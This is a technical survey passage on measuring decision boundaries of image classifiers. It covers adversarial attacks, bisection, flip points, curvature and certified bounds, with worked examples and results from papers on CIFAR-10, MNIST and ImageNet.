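Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by any amount d from −1 to 1. The source class has a logit of 4, class A has 2 + d and class B has −5d. At d = 0 the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Class B's logit changes five times as fast as class A's, but class A has more than seven times the probability, so the untargeted gradient points towards class A and the attack increases d. Even at d = 1, class A's logit is only 3, below the source class's 4, so the attack fails. An attack on the logit margin also fails, because the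 margin is measured against the strongest rival, which is class A. An attack aimed at class B decreases d and succeeds once d is below −0.8.

Random restarts would also work in this example, since an untargeted cross-entropy attack that starts below about −0.07 moves towards class B. But with thousands of pixels, random starting points may rarely lead towards the right class, whereas attacking each target in a list ensures that every one is tried.

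Experiments offer limited direct support for this. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, a single 40-step targeted PGD run reduced accuracy to 92.7%, compared with 93.2% for an untargeted run and 90.4% for 20 untargeted restarts. AutoAttack's larger gains over PGD also come from a different loss and adaptive step sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of targeting. On Pan's networks, the two versions of Auto-PGD found nearly all the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found, and the other two attacks lowered accuracy by at most a further 0.02 points.

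AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. That covers every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but leaves out 990 on ImageNet. A class with a low logit can still have a nearby boundary if its logit rises steeply, so on data with many classes AutoAttack may never target the class whose boundary is nearest.

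## Direct measurements of where boundaries lie and how they bend

An attack that misses its target can still be used to measure a boundary. The experimenter ignores the attack's length and moves from the image along its direction until the label changes, then records the distance and the class on the other side. To find the crossing by bisection, the experimenter starts with two points on the line that have different labels, tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001 and require no gradients.

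In the three-class example, bisection along the one-step attack's line converges on a boundary with the third class at ε = 0.333, and the line never reaches the target class. Along the line to the iterative attack's endpoint, (0.8, −0.2), bisection finds a crossing into the target class at an L-infinity distance of 0.727. This is a better estimate of the distance to the target region than the endpoint's 0.8, but the region begins at 0.6.

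Bisection can go wrong when a line crosses more than one boundary. Suppose that at position ε along a line, the source class's logit is 2, a third class's is 1 + 4ε and the target's is 6ε. The label changes to the third class at ε = 0.25 and to the target at ε = 0.5. A search for any change of label should correctly return 0.25, while a search for the target's label should correctly return 0.5.

*Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) presents a tool for measuring the boundary between two chosen classes. The tool makes a targeted adversarial example, attacks that example to return it to the source class, and bisects between the two examples until the two classes' probabilities differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.0001. If a midpoint falls in a third class, the search stops and reports failure. On the line just described, a search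 between 0 and 0.6 would fail at its first midpoint, 0.3.

### Flip points and fixed budgets

Bisection gives the distance to the boundary in one direction, which may not be the shortest distance. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched for the closest flip point, their term for a point on the boundary, by minimising its L2 distance to the image. Their network distinguished ships from airplanes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers summarising each image as input rather than its pixels, and classified 84% of test images correctly. They could not prove that the points they found were the closest possible, but several optimisation programs almost always agreed, and some found a closer point for fewer than 5% of images.

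These flip points provide a check on the gradient's direction. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed that direction until the label changed, the crossing was on average 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip point. For 7% of the data, however, the line left the range of valid images before it met a boundary. The angle between the gradient's direction and the direction of the closest flip point also tended to grow with the distance to that point, so one gradient is least reliable for the images that are hardest to attack. There were only two classes, so no third class could lie in the path, and 1.06 is probably close to the best average that one gradient can achieve.

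They also showed that the distortion from a fixed-budget attack can be a misleading measure of distance to the boundary. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an iterative attack on one ship image produced an image 0.494 from the original, while the closest flip point was 0.178 away. The two directions differed by only 12.7 degrees. If the boundary were flat, the attack would have crossed it at about 0.182, so nearly all the excess distance came from continuing after the crossing. Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point, so an attack with a budget of 0.5 could not succeed on it.

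For the same reason, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, rejected PGD for measuring margins. They used DeepFool, which stops close to the boundary, and restricted its changes to chosen sets of directions. They dropped the usual limits on pixel values because they wanted the distance to the boundary even when the point there was not a valid image.

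### Boundaries follow the training data

Minimum-distance attacks can also be used to measure how a boundary moves during training. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) ran DeepFool after every epoch on 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. Most of their curves are for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in the same format as MNIST. Before training, the images lay very close to a boundary. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later, and it kept falling even when accuracy had almost stopped improving. Training and test images lay at about the same distance from the boundary.

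Mickisch and colleagues could not explain why distances to the decision boundary fell during normal training. Overfitting seemed unlikely because the distances shrank while test accuracy was still rising. Insufficient capacity also seemed unlikely because the same architectures had boundaries farther from the data when half of each training batch consisted of PGD examples. On MNIST, such training nearly doubled the average L2 distance. DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distances, so part of the fall in normal training could come from the search becoming easier. They recommended checking the distances with stronger attacks or formal verification.

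With both kinds of training, misclassified images were much closer to a boundary than correctly classified ones. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy loss moves the boundary towards misclassified images to correct them. A short distance to the boundary can therefore be a sign that the network's original label is wrong.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. They first trained a network on artificial points with 100 coordinates, in which one known direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 within the other 99, and 27.9 within one random three-dimensional subspace. The random subspace overlapped only slightly with the useful direction, so searching only there would have missed how close the boundary was.

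For photographs, nobody knows the useful directions in advance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided images into spatial frequencies, from gradual brightness changes to fine detail, and measured the margin in each band. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margin was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the margins were much more even. When they swapped high and low frequencies in the training images, the margins on MNIST and ImageNet largely swapped too. Removing high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images moved the boundary far away in those directions, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only about 3%. Because the network and training method stayed the same, these results are good evidence that the data determine which directions have a nearby boundary.

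Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used perturbations that were almost entirely low-frequency, yet the margins grew most in the high frequencies. The boundary evidently does not move simply by the length and in the direction of the training perturbations. In another test, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network after replacing 100 images with their adversarial versions. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the directions of the original attacks, but changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images.

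### Around an adversarial example

The same measurements can start from an adversarial example instead of the original image. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) followed random perpendicular directions from each starting point until the label changed. They used 784 directions on MNIST, searching each both forwards and backwards, and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. They moved in small, equal steps and recorded the first new class they reached. This avoids a problem with bisection, which can find a later crossing instead of the first, but it can still miss a region narrower than one step.

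The boundary is usually much farther away in a random direction than at its nearest point. If a flat boundary is at distance d, a direction whose cosine with the perpendicular is c meets it at distance d/c. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the cosine of a random direction is typically about 0.018 in size, so a random direction that points towards the boundary typically meets it about 55 times as far away as the nearest point. As expected, Tramèr and colleagues found that on MNIST the boundary was nearest along adversarial directions, farther away towards images of other classes and farthest in random directions.

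He et al. compared unaltered images with three kinds of untargeted adversarial example. The Carlini–Wagner examples lay just past a boundary, and in most directions a small further change restored the original class. One-step examples, made with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, typically lay deeper in the wrong region. Examples from OptMargin, a new iterative attack that requires the wrong label at 19 nearby points as well as at the example itself, also typically lay deeper. Around all three kinds, most directions led to a single neighbouring class.

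The depth of an example matters for a defence called region classification, which takes the most common label among random points near the input. He and colleagues tested it with 100 points per image:

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 95% | 71% |
| One-step | 16% | 16% |
| OptMargin | 1% | 5% |

The defence restored most labels after the Carlini–Wagner attack, although every one of those examples had fooled the undefended network. OptMargin shows that recomputing gradients does not by itself leave an example next to the boundary, because an iterative attack ends where further movement no longer improves its objective.

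This also explains why studies disagree about whether adversarial examples are unusually close to a boundary. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) reports a mean L2 distance to the nearest boundary of 0.37 for adversarial examples and 0.27 for natural images. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) used the number of attack steps as a rough measure of distance and found that natural images needed very few steps to reach a randomly chosen target class. Adversarial examples optimised to withstand random noise needed more, and the defence used the extra steps to detect them.

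He et al. found that PGD training moved the boundaries closer to unaltered images in random directions on MNIST, but farther away on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result is compatible with the longer distances that Mickisch et al. measured, because training can move the boundary away in the direction where it was nearest while bringing it closer in many others.

### Attacking an adversarial example again

If an adversarial example lies just past the boundary with its source class, a second attack should return it to that class. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) proposed recovering original labels this way in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*. The defender doesn't know the source class, so the second attack is untargeted. It lowers the network's confidence in the current label and stops when the label changes.

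They tested 1,000 successful examples for each combination of dataset and attack. These are the untargeted results on CIFAR-10, with DeepFool as the second attack:

| First attack | Mean L2 change, first attack | Mean L2 change, second attack | Cosine with the way back | Original label recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1.139 | 0.0032 | 0.367 | 99.1% |
| Iterative | 0.270 | 0.0005 | 0.585 | 99.7% |
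| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.0030 | 0.778 | 99.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.157 | 0.0003 | 0.978 | 99.8% |

All four attacks left the image next to a boundary, nearly always with the source class on the other side. These one-step examples were much closer to the boundary than those of He and colleagues, most likely because the software tried successively longer steps and stopped at the first success. The one-step attack crossed the boundary about seven times as far from the original image as the Carlini–Wagner attack did.

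The cosines help explain the difference. The shortest line from an image to a smooth boundary is perpendicular to it, and DeepFool's short return path is nearly perpendicular too. A cosine near 1 means the first attack took nearly the shortest route. The Carlini–Wagner attack was within about 12 degrees of the perpendicular, while the one-step attack was about 68 degrees off. Some of that gap comes from the norm, because a sign step changes pixels by equal amounts even when a perpendicular step would not. But the iterative attack also follows gradient signs, and it was only about 54 degrees off.

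Targeted attacks gave a very different result. Morimoto and colleagues aimed at the classes that the network ranked second to fifth on the original image, again using only successful examples. On CIFAR-10, with DeepFool as the second attack:

| Target's rank | One-step L2 change | Label recovered | Iterative L2 change | Label recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.06 | 96.6% | 0.27 | 99.4% |
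| Third | 6.08 | 27.1% | 0.35 | 93.6% |
| Fourth | 8.55 | 15.3% | 0.40 | 90.1% |
| Fifth | 9.18 | 12.2% | 0.44 | 84.7% |

When the target was only the third most likely class, nearly three quarters of the one-step examples failed to return to the source class after a short step back. If the label along a line changes from the source to another class at 0.25 and then to the target at 0.5, an attack that stops as soon as it reaches the target is next to that other class, so a short step back gives the other class's label. The iterative examples mostly entered the target region from the source's side. These results are the most direct evidence that other classes lie between the source and the target on one-step paths, which had until now only been inferred from the geometry.

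It is not complete proof, since a second attack can also start next to the source region and go the wrong way. Morimoto and colleagues illustrate both kinds of failure with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions, but such plots distort distances and cannot show how common each kind is. For the lower-ranked targets, the one-step changes also average more than three times the largest L2 change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

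### Fifty perpendicular directions

An attack finds one nearby point on the boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how many other directions also lead to one. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. Each architecture came in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. For every image they did the following:

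1. Run an iterative untargeted attack to find the smallest L2 change that gives a wrong label while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.
2. Run it again with the condition that the new change must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.
3. Stop after 50 changes.
4. Draw 100 random directions from the subspace that the changes span, and bisect along each to find the boundary.

The attack minimises the reciprocal of the source class's cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the length of the perturbation, with the penalty's weight set by binary search. The attack can end in any wrong class, so the distances do not measure how far an input is from a chosen target class.

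Paiton and colleagues tabulated accuracy at several distances. Dividing by each network's accuracy on unaltered images gives the number of the 100 images that had a boundary within reach along the first and tenth directions:

| L2 distance | Normal training, first | Normal training, tenth | Adversarial training, first | Adversarial training, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
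| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the normally trained network, the tenth direction reached a boundary within 0.25 for 89 images, almost as many as the first direction did. The search found all 50 directions for every image. Distances kept growing as the search added directions, but most of the growth came in the first few. Random directions between the 50 axes usually met the boundary at similar distances. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, not isolated pockets as Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested.

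The count of 50 also implies that the boundary around these images bends. If the source region had nine flat sides, one for each wrong class, then after at most nine of the shortest perpendicular changes, any further perpendicular direction would run parallel to every side and never cross one (ignoring limits on pixel values).

The measured distances between the axes are probably underestimates, because Paiton and colleagues counted only crossings at valid pixel values, and the missing crossings are likely to be the more distant ones. In some subspaces, this restriction left as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the normally trained network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The problem was worse on MNIST, where most pixels are already black or white. In six-dimensional subspaces of the normally trained network, 90% of the sampled crossings were outside the valid range, and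 for more than 95% of images the search found fewer than 30 directions.

In earlier counts of perpendicular adversarial directions, He et al. and Tramèr et al. clipped pixel values after choosing the directions, which changes the angles between them. Paiton et al. reproduced both procedures on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular after clipping. The average of 44 adversarial directions that Tramèr et al. reported for one network is therefore not a reliable count of independent directions, although the clipped images did fool the network.

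### Measuring the bend

Curvature describes how quickly a surface departs from its tangent plane. A circle of radius r has a curvature of 1/r, so a smaller circle bends more sharply. A decision boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point, measured along perpendicular directions on the surface. In Paiton and colleagues' convention, curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away.

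Paiton and colleagues calculated these values from the second derivatives of the difference between two logits, zᵢ − zⱼ, which is zero on the boundary. Many networks use activation functions with sharp corners, where second derivatives don't exist, so the researchers trained ResNet-50 networks with a smooth activation. They also checked their formula on spheres, whose curvature is known. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, where every principal curvature should be 1, one earlier formula was wrong by 150 on average and another by 0.1, while theirs was correct to within rounding error. Older curvature figures may therefore be unreliable, though Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier formulas could be right for the cases they were originally used to study.

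The main measurements used 50 images and ten adversarial directions for each. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, so the surface is shaped more like a saddle than a bowl. For normally trained networks, the average curvature near the images tended to be negative. The boundary bent more sharply at points found by the attack than at points between two test images, and more sharply within the attack's subspaces than within random ones. A study that samples random directions will therefore underestimate how sharply the boundary bends where attacks cross it.

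Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially near the images, and made much more difference than the choice of architecture. This fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that resistant networks are closer to linear around their inputs. The result for the larger architecture is less certain because the calculation required so much compute that it covered only ten images and eight directions.

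Paiton and colleagues also recorded which classes lay across the boundary. Adversarial training made the mix of classes more even for eight of the ten source classes on ResNet-50, but for only six on WideResNet-70-16. The mix's entropy, averaged over the source classes, rose from 1.52 to 1.70 on ResNet-50 and from 1.59 to 1.66 on WideResNet-70-16. For cats, entropy rose on one network and fell on the other. Part of the average increase may have occurred because the search had to go farther from each image to reach an adversarially trained network's boundary, and so could meet more classes.

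### What a flat picture leaves out

Researchers often illustrate boundaries with a two-dimensional slice, choosing an image and two directions, then classifying every point on the plane and colouring it by label. Unlike a t-SNE drawing, a slice preserves distances, but it shows only the boundaries that the plane meets nearby. If a CIFAR-10 image is 0.16 from a flat boundary, a random plane through the image would typically meet that boundary about 39 times as far away, at a distance of about 6.3. A picture that extends 2 in each direction would then show a single colour.

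Using adversarial directions as the axes of a slice makes boundaries visible, but which boundaries appear depends on the attack. A slice along an untargeted direction may show the nearest wrong class and omit the target class. Paiton and colleagues chose planes that contained the farthest boundary point they had sampled, so their slices emphasise the places where the boundary recedes. A straight line between two images of the same class can also leave that class's region. In the experiment with ships, 89% of straight lines between pairs of correctly classified ships stayed in the ship region, and the other 11% left it and came back.

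*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) instead proposes measuring the size of the whole boundary by estimating the volume of a thin tube around it. In two dimensions, a strip of width 0.02 around a curve 10 units long has an area of about 0.2, so dividing the area by the width gives the curve's approximate length. The same idea works in higher dimensions if the tube is thin enough. A large size suggests a complicated boundary, but the measurement does not show which images lie near it.

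### Bounds from the other side

The distance to any boundary crossing that an attack finds is an upper bound on the shortest distance to the boundary. Certified methods give lower bounds by proving that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. A simple certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. If the source class's logit exceeds the target class's by g, and that gap can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, the target region is at least g/L away.

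In the three-class example, where the logits are linear, the certified lower bound on the distance to the target is 0.5, equal to the linear estimate. Bisection along the iterative attack's direction gave an upper bound of 0.727. The true distance, 0.6, lies between the two bounds. For the third class, the lower bound is 2/6, or about 0.333, and the one-step attack crosses the boundary at exactly that distance. A certified lower bound for the nearest wrong class also holds for every target, but the bound for a specific target can be higher.

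A good value for L is hard to find in a deep network. *ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reviews several methods. Multiplying the constants of all the layers is easy but usually gives a bound far too small to be useful. CLEVER estimates the constant near one image from samples, so its result is not guaranteed. Solvers such as Reluplex can prove statements about the network itself, but they take hours on networks that are tiny by current standards.

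On small networks, solvers can compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, which shows how close an attack comes to the minimum. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the Carlini–Wagner attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of the shortest possible distance. It also confirmed that adversarial training had moved the boundary, increasing the distance to the nearest adversarial example by an average of 423% on the MNIST networks tested. These figures do not carry over to larger networks. On a larger, adversarially trained MNIST network, FAB later found much closer examples than the Carlini–Wagner attack had, and no solver could determine how much closer the nearest one was.
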